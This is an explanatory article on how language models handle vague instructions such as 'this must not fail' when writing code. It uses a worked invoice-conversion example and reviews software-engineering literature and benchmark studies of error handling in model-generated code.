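# How language models interpret vague robustness instructions when they write code

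## What "must not fail" can mean in a program

A language model is a program that produces text, including source code, in response to a written request, or prompt. People who ask for code often add that it "must not fail", or that it should be "robust" or "reliable". Such a robustness instruction leaves open which failures matter and what the program should do when one occurs. The model's code settles both points, whether or not anyone notices. Few experiments vary the wording of these instructions directly. Most of the evidence on how models respond comes from related work on error handling in generated code, specification gaming (meeting a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose), and requirements engineering (the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out what a program's users need).

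Engineers usually sort requirements into two kinds. A functional requirement states something the program has to do, such as converting an invoice into euros. A quality requirement, called a non-functional requirement in many older texts, states how well the program has to do it, such as how fast, securely or reliably. Vogelsang, Eckhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice*, found no common agreement on what a quality requirement is, even though an ISO standard defines the term. They summarise an earlier analysis of 11 industrial specifications, in which many requirements labelled "quality" described what the program should do. They also report that specifications usually describe quality requirements vaguely and often without numbers, much as a person does when typing "this must not fail" into a prompt.

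"Must not fail" is on that border. A programmer can only act on it by choosing behaviour, such as what the code does when a service doesn't respond, even though the phrase sounds like a statement about quality.

### A nightly job and five ways to write it

Suppose a company runs a job every night that converts 1,000 invoices from foreign currencies into euros. For each invoice the job sends a request over the network to an exchange-rate service, and 2% of these calls time out: no answer arrives within the time limit. (A careful programmer would fetch each currency's rate once and reuse it. One call per invoice keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.) In the programming language Python, the core of the job takes three lines, the last two of which run once for every invoice:

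```python
for invoice in invoices:
    rate = get_rate(invoice.currency)
    invoice.euros = invoice.amount * rate
```

When a call times out, `get_rate` has no number to return, so it raises an exception, a signal that the code cannot continue normally. If nothing else in the program handles the exception, the program crashes, meaning it stops with an error message. A programmer can prevent this with an exception handler, code that catches the exception and determines what happens next. In Python, the risky step goes in a `try` block, and the lines under `except` run only if that step fails. Those lines might repeat the call (a retry) or use another value in place of the missing one (a fallback).

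The finance manager asks a model for this job and adds "this must not fail". The three lines above are one possible answer. They stop the run at the first timeout, on average after 49 conversions. The run finishes only if all 1,000 calls succeed, and the chance of that is 0.98 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 600 million. But this version never produces a wrong amount, which is what some finance managers would mean by the instruction.

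A second program tries each call up to three times:

```python
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        rate = get_rate(invoice.currency)
        break
    except TimeoutError:
        if attempt == 2:
            raise
```

Python counts from zero, so attempt 2 is the third, and `raise` passes the exception on if that attempt fails too.

Another program catches the timeout and carries on with a fixed rate:

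```python
try:
    rate = get_rate(invoice.currency)
except TimeoutError:
    rate = 1.0
```

Every invoice now receives a figure in euros. If a yen is worth 0.006 euros, an invoice for 500,000 yen should come to €3,000, but after a timeout it comes to €500,000, which somebody will probably notice. A clerk could easily miss a smaller error, such as an invoice for 1,000 dollars that comes to €1,000 instead of €900 when the true rate is 0.90.

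If the last line is `rate = yesterday[invoice.currency]`, the program falls back to yesterday's rate. The errors are smaller, usually a fraction of a percent, but nothing on the invoice shows that its rate is a day old.

The last program finishes the invoices it can and puts the others on a list for a person to deal with:

```python
for invoice in invoices:
    try:
        rate = get_rate(invoice.currency)
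    except TimeoutError:
        set_aside.append(invoice)
        continue
    invoice.euros = invoice.amount * rate
if set_aside:
    alert_accounts(set_aside)
```

On an ordinary night it converts about 980 invoices, sets about 20 aside and sends an alert to the accounts department.

### What retries can and cannot do

Of the five, the retry looks most like a real fix, and on ordinary nights it is one. A single call fails with probability 0.02. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one timeout doesn't make the next more likely, all three fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008. Across 1,000 invoices a night, that is 0.008 expected failures, or about one failed invoice every 125 nights.

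Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, considers how to show that an operation and all of its safeguards will not fail together. Multiplying their separate chances of failure gives the chance that they all fail only if the failures are independent. He thinks independence is unlikely for a complex operation, because the operation and its safeguards tend to need some of the same resources, such as a database. In the invoice job, the shared resource is the exchange-rate service. If it is down all night, the second and third attempts fail for the same reason as the first, and no invoice gets a rate.

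Even rare outages can account for most of the missing rates. If the service is down for one whole night in 200, the job leaves an average of about five invoices a night without a current rate, some 600 times the figure of 0.008. Retries can also add a problem. A version that tries three times before moving on to the next invoice makes 3,000 failed calls during an outage. With a time limit of 30 seconds per call, these take 25 hours, so the next night's run begins before this one ends.

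A retry also doesn't determine what happens to an invoice when the third attempt fails. The code above stops the run. A model could just as easily have written `rate = 1.0` instead, and the program would look almost the same.

### Robustness, reliability and correctness

The usual definition of robustness comes from standard 610.12, a glossary of software terms from the engineers' association IEEE (1990). It defines robustness as the "degree" to which a system "can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Ladkin notes that the definition survives in the 2017 edition of the standard that replaced the glossary, and he draws attention to the word "degree". Strictly, robustness is then a matter of how robust a program is, and asking whether it is robust has at most a derivative meaning.

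Ladkin then argues that the "stressful conditions" hardly apply to software, since heat and damp affect a computer but not the logic of its instructions, which leaves only the invalid inputs. That seems too narrow for a program that depends on a network. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues count outside providers, information sources and communication links as part of a system's environment. By that definition, an exchange-rate service that doesn't respond is a stressful condition, and the invoice job's robustness depends on how it handles that.

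Reliability is a different property. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Glossary Computer System Software Development Terminology*, compiled largely from existing standards, defines it as the ability to perform required functions under stated conditions for a specified period. A claim of reliability therefore needs to state the conditions and the period. The job could be highly reliable when the rate service is up, but not robust at all when it is down.

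The FDA glossary defines correctness in three senses: freedom from faults, agreement with the specified requirements, and agreement with what users need and expect, "whether specified or not". The program with the fixed rate of 1.0 is correct in the second sense if the specification reads "give every invoice a euro amount and do not stop", but it is wrong in the third.

A lecture slide from UC Irvine describes software as robust if it behaves "reasonably" in circumstances that the specification did not anticipate. It adds that if anyone could define "reasonable" precisely, robustness would become correctness. A model given a robustness instruction is in a similar position, because the instruction covers the circumstances that its author has not thought through, and the model has to decide what "reasonable" means.

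*Quality Matters*, a column from the programmers' association ACCU, quotes Steve McConnell's definition of a robust system as one that "continues to function" under bad inputs or stress. This omits the IEEE's "correctly", though McConnell may well have taken it for granted. Read literally, his definition means the program that converts yen at 1.0 counts as fully robust because it keeps running through any outage, while under the IEEE definition it is not robust at all for the invoices concerned.

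### Ambiguous, vague and incomplete

An expression is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, vague if its meaning has no clear boundary, and incomplete if it leaves out something the reader needs. "This must not fail" is all three, and fixing one problem does not fix the others.

"Fail" can mean that the program stops, that some invoices have no euro amount in the morning, or that some amounts are wrong. If it means stopping, setting 20 invoices aside is acceptable. If it means leaving the batch incomplete, setting them aside is a failure and using yesterday's rate is a success. If it means producing a wrong amount, the program that stops at the first timeout has not failed.

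"Robust" has the same problem, and it has had consequences in British courts. Ladkin traces the word through two cases about Horizon, the Post Office's system for recording branch transactions. At the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who ran a post office, the prosecution used "robust" to mean that any computer error would have been obvious to her, so missing money pointed to a crime. The judge's summary of the prosecution case combined "robust" with "reliable". The court convicted Misra and sent her to prison. In a 2019 civil case, counsel for the Post Office used "robust" to mean a low risk that bugs would cause lasting shortfalls in branch accounts. None of these uses matched the IEEE sense. The judgment in the civil case later established that Horizon had displayed "phantom transactions", which no user had made and which were far from obvious to anyone.

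Choosing one meaning of "fail" still leaves the requirement vague. If failing means leaving the batch incomplete, it is unclear whether one missing invoice counts, or only 20 or 400. If an old rate is acceptable, it is unclear how old it can be. According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (Chopra, 2012), a requirement is certainly vague if a person watching the system at work can tell neither that it has met the requirement nor that it has violated it. "Must not fail" does not quite meet this condition, since nearly everyone would call a crash a violation. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so "must not fail" can still be vague, and there is no such agreement about cases short of a crash. Chopra also describes an engineer who is told that "goods will be ordered quickly". The engineer can always pick a meaning for "quickly", say two days, and build a system that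 meets it, but has then made a business decision that belonged to the customer. A model that picks yesterday's rate likewise makes an accounting decision that belonged to the company.

According to Avižienis and colleagues, a dependability specification must state how frequent and how severe failures may be, for which classes of fault, and in what environment. The invoice instruction states none of this. It doesn't mention timeouts or outages, and it gives no deadline for the batch. Taken literally, it implies that failures may never happen, which is a different problem. Avižienis and colleagues warn that very high requirements set without justification raise costs and can make a project fail. Their example is a replacement for the US air traffic control system. The first contract allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and a new one in 1994 allowed five minutes. Requirements engineering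 has methods for working out the missing details, but one-line prompts rarely use them.

### Three outcomes

A simple model helps to compare the programs. Each invoice ends the night in exactly one of three ways. Its amount may be correct. The job may have failed to convert it properly and reported this to the user, or to the code that called the job, which makes a signalled failure. Or the amount may be wrong or missing while the job presents its work as a success, and that is a silent failure. Since nothing else can happen,

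P(correct) + P(signalled failure) + P(silent failure) = 1.

The figures below are the expected numbers of invoices in each group for an ordinary night and for an outage that lasts all night. An invoice at yesterday's rate counts as wrong, assuming the company needs the current rate.

| Program | Ordinary night: correct / signalled / silent | Outage: correct / signalled / silent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first timeout | 49 / 951 / 0 | 0 / 1,000 / 0 |
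| Three attempts, then set aside and alert | 999.992 / 0.008 / 0 | 0 / 1,000 / 0 |
| Fixed rate of 1.0 | 980 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| Yesterday's rate, unmarked | 980 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| Set aside and alert | 980 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 1,000 / 0 |

The distinction between signalled and silent failures follows Avižienis and colleagues, who call them "signaled" and "unsignaled". They reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers no service at all. In their taxonomy, a fault, here the timeout, produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, such as 1.0 stored as the yen rate. The error becomes a failure once it affects what the system delivers, here an invoice for €500,000.

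They then classify failures by domain, detectability, consistency and consequences. The domain covers wrong content and wrong timing, such as a batch that takes 25 hours. Detectability is whether the failure is signalled, and consistency is whether all users see the same wrong service. Consequences range from minor, where the harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where the harm is orders of magnitude greater. The two fallbacks in the table differ in their consequences. If yesterday's rate is off by 0.3%, the €3,000 invoice is wrong by €9, while the fixed rate of 1.0 makes it wrong by €497,000.

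Avižienis and colleagues also describe degraded modes, in which a system delivers a reduced service and signals the reduction to its users. The program that uses yesterday's rate could do this with one more line of code, which would mark each affected invoice "converted at yesterday's rate". The figures on those 20 invoices would stay the same, but the invoices would move from the silent column to the signalled one. Someone has to see the mark, though, so the failure would still be silent if the program only recorded it in a log file that nobody opens.

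The most common plain reading of the instruction is "never crash". A crash is one form of signalled failure, so this rule limits only the middle term of the sum, and the three terms must still add up to 1. A program can obey the rule by replacing the crash with a gentler signal, as the set-aside version does, by retrying until more of the amounts are correct, or by moving cases into silent failure. "Never crash" does not distinguish between these responses, and silent failure takes three extra lines and no information about exchange rates. During an all-night outage, no current rate is available, so P(correct) is zero however the program is written, and every invoice must become either a signalled failure or a silent one. The program with the fixed rate does not crash, but it reports a complete run of 1,000 conversions that are all wrong.

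## When a program should stop and when it should carry on

Judging whether a model handled an error correctly requires a view of what correct handling is, and engineers disagree about that. Some want a program to stop as soon as something goes wrong. Others would let part of it crash and restart, or keep the whole program running despite the error.

### Failing fast

Shore (2004) argues for stopping in *Fail Fast*. His example is a web system that reads its maximum number of connections from a configuration file. If the setting is missing, a common approach is to return a default value, such as 10. A program that fails fast instead raises an exception that names the missing setting and the file. If a developer mistypes the setting's name during a minor upgrade, the system with the default seems fine until customers run into unexplained slowdowns, and finding the cause could take days. Had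 the program raised an exception, it would have stopped straight away and the developer would have fixed the typo in 30 seconds.

Shore measured nothing, so these times are only illustrations, but an error plausibly gets harder to trace the longer it goes unnoticed. He also says "a crash is never appropriate" once customers are using the software, and he recommends one handler at the outermost level of the program to report every unexpected exception. In his batch-processing example, this handler pages an administrator and continues with the next transaction, much like the set-aside version of the invoice job. He objects to catch-all handlers deeper in the code because they keep exceptions from reaching the outer one.

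*Fail Fast and User Interaction* (Shore, 2005) includes a reader's objection that if a user has left out several settings, a program that stops at the first missing one will fail again for each of the others. The program could avoid this by checking every setting before it stops and listing all the missing ones.

The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Fail Fast, Fail Often* gives another reason for low-level code to fail openly. A function that copies a file could keep retrying for an hour, but the application that called it may have access to another server that would work just as well. The application can switch only if the function reports the failure.

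### Crashing and restarting

Stopping does less harm if something else restarts the failed part. Programs written in Erlang, a language Ericsson engineers developed for telephone systems, rely on such restarts. *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (Armstrong, 2003) describes how these programs consist of many isolated processes, so that one can crash without damaging the others. Worker processes do the job, while supervisor processes monitor them and restart any that fail. If a restart doesn't help, the supervisor should try a simpler task.

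Armstrong also says that a program should raise an exception when its specification doesn't say what to do. He complains that many programmers treat gaps in the specification as "an opportunity for creative guess-work". By this rule, a model given a robustness instruction should write code that lets the timeout stop the process instead of making up an exchange rate of 1.0.

His main evidence comes from the AXD301, an Ericsson network switch with over 1.1 million lines of Erlang. He searched Ericsson's trouble reports for errors the switch had recovered from, and found one test in which the software logged several errors while traffic continued normally. A few chosen reports can show that recovery happens, but not how often, and they don't compare Erlang with anything else. The switch's chief software architect found that restarting a failed process often worked, but when it didn't, restarting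 the level above generally didn't help either. The engineers only partly used the approach of falling back to simpler tasks.

Restarting works best on transient faults. Armstrong quotes a conjecture by the computer scientist Jim Gray that most software faults in production are transient and that a second attempt therefore usually succeeds. Restarting does not fix a bug that the same input triggers every time.

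Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, go further and remove the orderly shutdown. A crash-only program stops only by crashing and starts only by running its recovery code. They argue that any program has to survive crashes anyway, so a separate shutdown procedure only adds code that can go wrong. Recovery code also becomes more dependable if it runs at every start. In a casual comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to reboot cleanly and 48 seconds to reboot after a crash. Their prototype completed 78% more client requests under faults than a version that wasn't crash-only.

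The design requires important data to sit in separate stores that survive a crash, and most requests to be idempotent, meaning that repeating one does no further harm. Charging a card, for example, is idempotent only if the system keeps track of the charges it has already made. Candea and Fox also say that their proposal does not handle data errors, so it does not protect against a component that keeps running and returns a wrong exchange rate.

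### Continuing through errors

*Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) describes a way to let programs in the language C carry on after memory errors instead of stopping. A C program can write past the end of a block of memory, which may corrupt other data, crash the program or let an attacker take control. The researchers built a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, that adds checks to memory accesses. The program then discards any write that would land outside its block and uses a made-up value for any read that would. The made-up values run through the small integers, because a loop waiting for a particular value might otherwise never end.

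They tested the compiler on five common programs with known memory errors: the mail readers Pine and Mutt, the web server Apache, the mail transfer program Sendmail and the file manager Midnight Commander. In Pine, one message with an unusual sender field crashed the ordinary version at startup, before the user could read any mail. A version that stopped at the first memory error also quit before the user could read mail. The failure-oblivious version cut the field short in the message list, where the change wasn't visible, and kept working. Restarting Pine would not have helped, because the message was still in the mailbox. Apache already replaced its crashed processes, but under an attack that kept triggering the error, the failure-oblivious version still handled about 5.7 times as many requests as the version that stopped.

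The discarded and made-up data did little harm. Some of it went into calculations that had no effect on the result, and some produced an input that the program's existing checks rejected. Mutt, for example, cut a folder name short, requested a folder that didn't exist from the mail server, and handled the server's error message normally. Errors also rarely carried over from one request to the next.

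Rinard and colleagues expect worse results in numerical programs, where one error can spread through much of the computation. The invoice job is a mixed case. A bad rate for one invoice doesn't affect the next, but it goes straight into the amount due, and no later step rejects it.

They also worry that developers will be less careful if they know the program can tolerate their mistakes, and they suggest banning the technique during development. Their position is therefore closer to Shore's than their titles suggest, since his best example is a mistake that a developer can fix immediately.

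### Faulty handlers in five distributed systems

Error-handling code can be wrong, whichever policy it follows. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 failures in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis, five systems for storing or processing large amounts of data. They drew the failures at random from severe bug reports dated 2010 or later. Two people examined each failure separately, then agreed on a classification. The team reproduced 73 of the failures.

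Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data. In 92% of these 48, the software signalled a non-fatal error that other code then mishandled. The same was true of 25% of the remaining failures.

The mistakes were often simple. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or only logged it. In another 8% it caught too broad a class of exceptions and shut down the whole cluster, and in 2% it had a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment in place of code. Another 23% involved mistakes that any test running the handler would have exposed. Another 34% were complex bugs in cases the developers had not foreseen.

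Either stopping or carrying on after an error can be disastrous. HBase once failed partway through splitting a large table, after removing the old table's record but before creating the new ones. The handler logged "split failed" and carried on, and HBase lost the data. In HDFS, a brief glitch in the central server raised an exception, and a handler meant for a different problem caught it and shut down every storage node. The developers fixed both by adding a retry.

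In Yuan and colleagues' study, ignored errors caused about three times as many catastrophes as excessive shutdowns. This ratio doesn't measure how much safer it is to shut down, because the study sampled only failures, and an error that a handler deals with properly never leads to a bug report. The study is better evidence that having a handler for an error doesn't ensure that the program deals with it properly. The developers had checked for the error in all but one case, so counting the `try` blocks in these systems would have overstated their robustness.

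### When a fallback is worth having

Amazon almost never uses fallbacks in its distributed systems, according to *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), an article from its cloud business, AWS. But AWS accepts that some fallbacks are necessary. For example, if an airport's display boards go out, passengers still need to find their gates, so staff have to write flight information on whiteboards, even though these are hard to read and easy to get wrong.

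A short calculation shows when a fallback is worth its errors. Suppose the intended method has just failed. Signalling the failure costs Cs. A fallback value is acceptable with probability a, in which case it costs nothing. Otherwise it becomes a silent failure, which costs Cw. The expected cost of the fallback is therefore (1 − a)Cw, and it pays when

(1 − a)Cw < Cs, or equivalently a > 1 − Cs/Cw.

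In the invoice job, suppose each invoice the program sets aside takes 5 euros' worth of a clerk's time, and a wrong invoice costs 200 euros to correct. Using a substitute rate is then cheaper only if a, the probability that the rate is acceptable, exceeds 1 − 5/200 = 0.975. If yesterday's rate is acceptable 99% of the time, using it costs 2 euros on average, less than the 5 euros for setting the invoice aside. At 95%, it costs 10 euros, which is more. The fixed rate of 1.0 is almost never acceptable, so using it costs nearly 200 euros on average.

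Whether the fallback is worth building also depends on how often timeouts happen, which the condition leaves out. With 20 timeouts a night, the 99% fallback saves 60 euros a night. With one a year, it saves 3 euros a year, which won't cover the cost of writing the code. The value of a can also change while the program runs. Five days into an outage, the last known rate is five days old, and a fallback that began above the threshold may have dropped below it.

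Other programs have very different costs. The figures below are invented, and only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold.

| Fallback | Cost of a signalled failure (Cs) | Cost of a silent failure (Cw) | Pays if a exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video player repeats the last frame | €0.10 | €0.01 | Always pays |
| Café accepts a €3 card payment without the bank's answer | €1 | €3 | 0.67 |
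| Shop ships a €1,000 laptop without the bank's answer | €30 | €1,000 | 0.97 |
| Drug pump guesses a missing sensor reading | €50 | €1,000,000 | 0.99995 |
| Pacemaker switches to a fixed rate when its sensor fails | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | 0 |

A video player should carry on by repeating a frame, even if that frame is always wrong, because an error message would annoy the viewer more. For payments, the threshold for stopping depends on the amount. A drug pump can stop and sound an alarm if a nurse is nearby, but a pacemaker that stops may kill a patient who depends on it, so almost any fallback is better than none.

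Armstrong (2017) ranked systems similarly in a conference keynote, from satellites, where failure is very expensive, through banks and telephones down to Netflix. In *Building highly available systems in Erlang*, Armstrong (2012) listed pacemakers and aircraft control as separate types of system from the Internet applications he covered. Applying his advice to let processes crash to a pacemaker would need further argument.

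Flagging a fallback changes the costs again. Suppose the invoice job marks each invoice that uses yesterday's rate, checking each marked invoice takes 1 euro's worth of a clerk's time, and an error costs only 20 euros because the company is expecting it. The expected cost is 1 + (1 − a) × 20 euros, which is below 5 whenever a exceeds 0.8. At a = 0.9, the marked fallback costs 3 euros, compared with 5 for setting the invoice aside and 20 for an unmarked fallback. At a = 0.999, marking is wasteful because the clerk checks 1,000 invoices to find one error.

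The same goes for the other programs. A notice about every repeated frame would spoil the film, but the shop could mark the order "awaiting payment" and hold the laptop for a day. The pacemaker could keep pacing and alert the clinic. Current AWS guidance lists both graceful degradation (switching to a degraded mode) and failing fast as best practices for reliability.

Suppose two developers each ask a model for the function `get_rate` and add "this must not fail". One runs a travel website that shows rough prices in the visitor's currency, where yesterday's rate is fine and an error message would drive customers away. The other is writing the invoice job, where an unmarked old rate could put a wrong amount on a bill. The same instruction calls for different behaviour in the two programs, so a model can interpret it correctly only if it has information about what the code is for and the harm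 each kind of failure would do.

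## What models write when a prompt asks for reliability

The effect of a robustness instruction depends on what the model would have written without it. The instruction adds little if the model would have checked its inputs anyway, but studies of models from 2023 and 2024 suggest that they often left such checks out.

### Missing checks in ordinary code

*Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) compared code from four models with code human developers wrote for the same tasks. The tasks came from CoderEval, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) with 230 Java functions from open-source projects. For each function, the model received a description, some of the surrounding code and the function's first line, and wrote the rest. The models were two sizes each of DeepSeekCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, all small for language models at about 7 billion parameters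 or fewer.

To score the outputs, the researchers counted conditions, the true-or-false tests such as `x > 5` that decide which lines of a program run. Let A be the set of conditions in the model's function and B the set in the developers' version. The score, which they call the Relative Robustness Index, is

RRI = (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B|) / |B| − 1.

The term |A ∩ B| is the number of conditions in both versions, |A \ B| is the number only in the model's version, and α is the weight given to those extra conditions. If the developers' function checks for a missing input and for an empty list, a model's version with only one of these checks scores 1/2 − 1 = −0.5. A negative score means "less robust than the human version".

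On average, 43.1% of the outputs that compiled scored below zero, 42.9% scored zero and 14.1% scored above zero. The share below zero ranged from 33.9% for the larger Qwen model to 52.3% for the smaller DeepSeek model.

The index compares only how many conditions the two versions have, not what those conditions test. Li and colleagues set α to 1, so the two terms in the brackets add up to |A|, and the index reduces to |A|/|B| − 1. If a model dropped both checks in the example and added two pointless ones, its code would score 0, the same as the developers' code. The index also counts conditions that only control ordinary loops. Strictly, then, 43.1% is the share of outputs with fewer conditions than the human version.

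The manual review that followed is better evidence. Two of the researchers compared 400 low-scoring outputs with the originals and sorted the problems into nine types. About 90% of the problems were missing conditional checks, most often for null, Java's value for the absence of an object. Other missing checks were for a special value, such as a list of length zero, or for a number outside its permitted range. In 70% of cases the problem was in the first line of the model's code, where careful programmers usually validate inputs. Missing exception handlers were much rarer, but only about 3% of the developers' functions contained a handler.

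Li and colleagues also tested a version of their prompt that told the model to validate its inputs, check array bounds, handle runtime errors and avoid throwing exceptions if possible. They ran it on the same four models and a fifth, StarCoder2-7B. The average number of conditions per function rose by about 0.3 in three models, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in another. Although the prompt named the kinds of failure to handle, it made little difference for these small models.

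Li and colleagues' own remedy adjusts the model's word choices. A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, ranking the candidates for each position. Where the developers had written an `if` and the model had not, `if` still ranked third or higher in 69% of cases. Li and colleagues conclude that the models detect the need for a check but don't write one. Another explanation is that `if` is a common way to start a line of Java and may rank high in many places that don't need a check.

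Their next experiment gives some support to the more mundane explanation. They adjusted the smaller Qwen model so that `if` moved to first place whenever it ranked in the top three. This raised the average number of conditions per function from 1.97 to 5.40, compared with 2.03 in the developers' code. But the share of the developers' conditions that the model reproduced rose only from 42% to 50%, so most of the added conditions were checks the developers had not written. The model's Pass@1, the share of problems for which its first program passes all the tests, fell from 39.1% to 37.0%.

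Larger models of the period also left out protections. In *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, Zhong and Wang tested models on programmers' questions about Java libraries. According to Li and colleagues, 62% of GPT-4's code in that study misused a library, meaning it broke the rules for calling the library's functions.

### Ten ways to ask for error handling

In *RobuNFR*, Lin, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured what changes when a prompt specifies a quality of the code as well as its function. They cite an earlier benchmark, NoFunEval, on which Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that models often struggle with quality requirements. *RobuNFR* covers reliability, readability, performance and code design. For each quality, the researchers had ChatGPT write ten prompts with the same meaning, to separate the effect of the request from the effect of its wording.

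GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote solutions to two sets of short Python problems, 164 from HumanEval and 427 from MBPP. The researchers also scored the solutions on extended versions of both sets, which have about 100 tests per problem. They measured reliability by counting exception-handling statements, such as `try` blocks, per ten lines of code. Each cell below gives the average without a quality request, then the average over the ten reliability prompts.

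| Model | HumanEval: handling statements per ten lines | HumanEval: Pass@1 (%) | MBPP: handling statements per ten lines | MBPP: Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.036 → 1.342 | 72.50 → 68.29 | 0.011 → 1.601 | 67.82 → 42.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.026 → 0.942 | 90.55 → 88.29 | 0.130 → 1.584 | 74.43 → 71.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.037 → 1.177 | 89.39 → 81.83 | 0.069 → 1.354 | 75.97 → 69.32 |
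| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.022 → 1.006 | 86.22 → 73.05 | 0.041 → 1.115 | 72.37 → 47.45 |

On HumanEval, GPT-4o went from writing about one handling statement in every 385 lines to one in every 11. Every model made a similar jump, and every model solved fewer problems. GPT-4o solved about four fewer of the 164 problems on HumanEval, while GPT-3.5-turbo solved about 106 fewer of the 427 on MBPP.

The wording of the prompt mattered most for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its Pass@1 on MBPP had a standard deviation of 13.93 percentage points across the ten reliability prompts, compared with 0.48 when the prompt asked only for the function. Two people who asked it for reliable code in different words could have got code of very different quality. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation across the reliability prompts was only 0.88 points.

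Lin and colleagues also tested the common practice of getting a program first and then asking the model to improve its error handling. Neither this approach nor a single combined prompt was clearly safer. Averaged over six model versions, the two-step approach lowered scores more than the combined prompt on HumanEval (72.75% against 77.71%) but less on MBPP (61.04% against 58.00%). It also added somewhat fewer error-handling statements on both benchmarks.

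RobuNFR compares successive versions of each model and reports a large decline between two Claude versions, but that result is unreliable. The paper treats Haiku as an update of Sonnet, and the reliability scores in Sonnet's row appear to be GPT-4o's. The figures in the table above come from a separate comparison without these problems.

### A check that broke a correct function

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that takes the lengths of three sides and returns `True` if they form a right-angled triangle and `False` otherwise. After a reliability prompt, one model's solution checked that each side was a number, that each was positive, and that the three sides could form a triangle at all. Condensed to the part that matters, it looked like this:

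```python
def right_angle_triangle(a, b, c):
    x, y, z = sorted([a, b, c])
    if x + y <= z:
        raise ValueError("not a triangle")
    return x**2 + y**2 == z**2
```

The check is geometrically correct, because any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, and 1 + 2 is not more than 3. But the problem description includes sides of 1, 2 and 3 as an example, with `False` as the expected answer. The function raises an exception instead, so the solution fails its tests. Without the check, the last line would have compared 1 + 4 with 9 and returned `False`.

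The user asked for reliability, but the added check turned a correct result into what we called a signalled failure in the invoice job. A program that used this function to sort a long list of measurements would crash at the first set that didn't form a triangle, unless the calling code caught the exception.

Lin and colleagues say that such conflicts may lower Pass@1 unfairly, and suggest designing fairer benchmarks. That worry is reasonable when a description doesn't mention the input in question, but it doesn't apply to this function, whose description covered the case in words and by example. Lin and colleagues also found solutions that failed because of simpler errors, such as badly formed `try` blocks, but they don't report how many failures had each cause. The fall in Pass@1 therefore reflects both worse code and defensible choices that the tests rejected.

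Pass@1 also undervalues input checks, because benchmark tests mostly use valid inputs. A check that would catch a bad input usually doesn't raise the score, but one that wrongly rejects a valid input can make the whole solution fail. Counting error-handling statements has the opposite bias, since even a `try` block that hides an error raises the count. Neither metric measures how well the code would handle a real failure.

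The more serious limit is that all ten prompts mention errors or exceptions by name, and most ask for variety, as in "Implement multiple exception handling strategies". A model that puts a `try` block around a simple sum has done what this prompt asked, even if the sum didn't need one. RobuNFR shows that models will add exception handlers on request, and that the request can make the rest of the code worse. It doesn't show what models do when a user says only that the program "must not fail".

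The code-design prompts are a little more relevant to that question, because they ask for good code without mentioning errors. They tell the model to avoid "code smells", programmers' term for signs of poor structure, such as needlessly tangled branches. Error-handling statements on MBPP still rose from 0.130 to 0.363 per ten lines for GPT-4o and from 0.069 to 0.454 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Readability prompts had a similar but smaller effect on the Claude models, though not on GPT-4o. These models seem to have treated error handling as part of well-written code, so a vague request for quality could plausibly lead to added handlers. Models also respond to open-ended requests with other features and edits that nobody asked for.

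The newest model in RobuNFR dates from October 2024, and current models are far better at programming. The losses may have shrunk since then, as they did between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. But skill can't fully explain the size of the losses, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet started out almost as accurate as GPT-4o on HumanEval and lost more than three times as many points.

### A general instruction compared with a list of requirements

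*ARCHCODE* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested an instruction much closer to "make it robust". The prompt asks for code that meets four quality requirements, including robustness, described as resilience to invalid inputs, and reliability, described as handling errors gracefully. It doesn't specify which inputs are invalid or what counts as graceful handling. The same prompt also asks for speed and ease of maintenance, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of asking for robustness alone.

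They compared this instruction with ArchCode, a method that has the model state the requirements before it writes any code. The prompt shows an example problem with its list of requirements, and the model writes a similar list for the new function, covering its inputs and outputs, expected behaviour, edge cases (unusual but valid inputs, such as an empty list) and quality requirements. From this list, the model writes candidate programs and, separately, a set of tests. ArchCode then runs the candidates on the tests and picks those that do best.

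To score the results, Han and colleagues built HumanEval-NFR, which adds new tests to the 164 HumanEval problems. The robustness tests supply invalid inputs, such as a number where the function expects text. A program passes for reliability if it gets through all the tests without a runtime error, and for maintainability if its number of branches is within a set limit. The figures are the percentages of GPT-3.5-turbo's programs that passed.

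| What the model received | Robustness | Reliability | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 4.21 | 20.98 | 53.23 |
| The general instruction | 14.02 | 62.07 | 43.54 |
| ArchCode's list of requirements, without test-based selection | 25.24 | 54.33 | 44.15 |
| ArchCode in full | 40.86 | 68.53 | 56.43 |
| ArchCode in full and the general instruction | 43.46 | 92.46 | 54.21 |

The general instruction more than tripled the robustness score, though from a very low base. It lowered the maintainability score by about ten points, probably because each added check is another branch. But when the model outlined its program first, the same instruction raised the robustness score only from 7.32 to 7.62.

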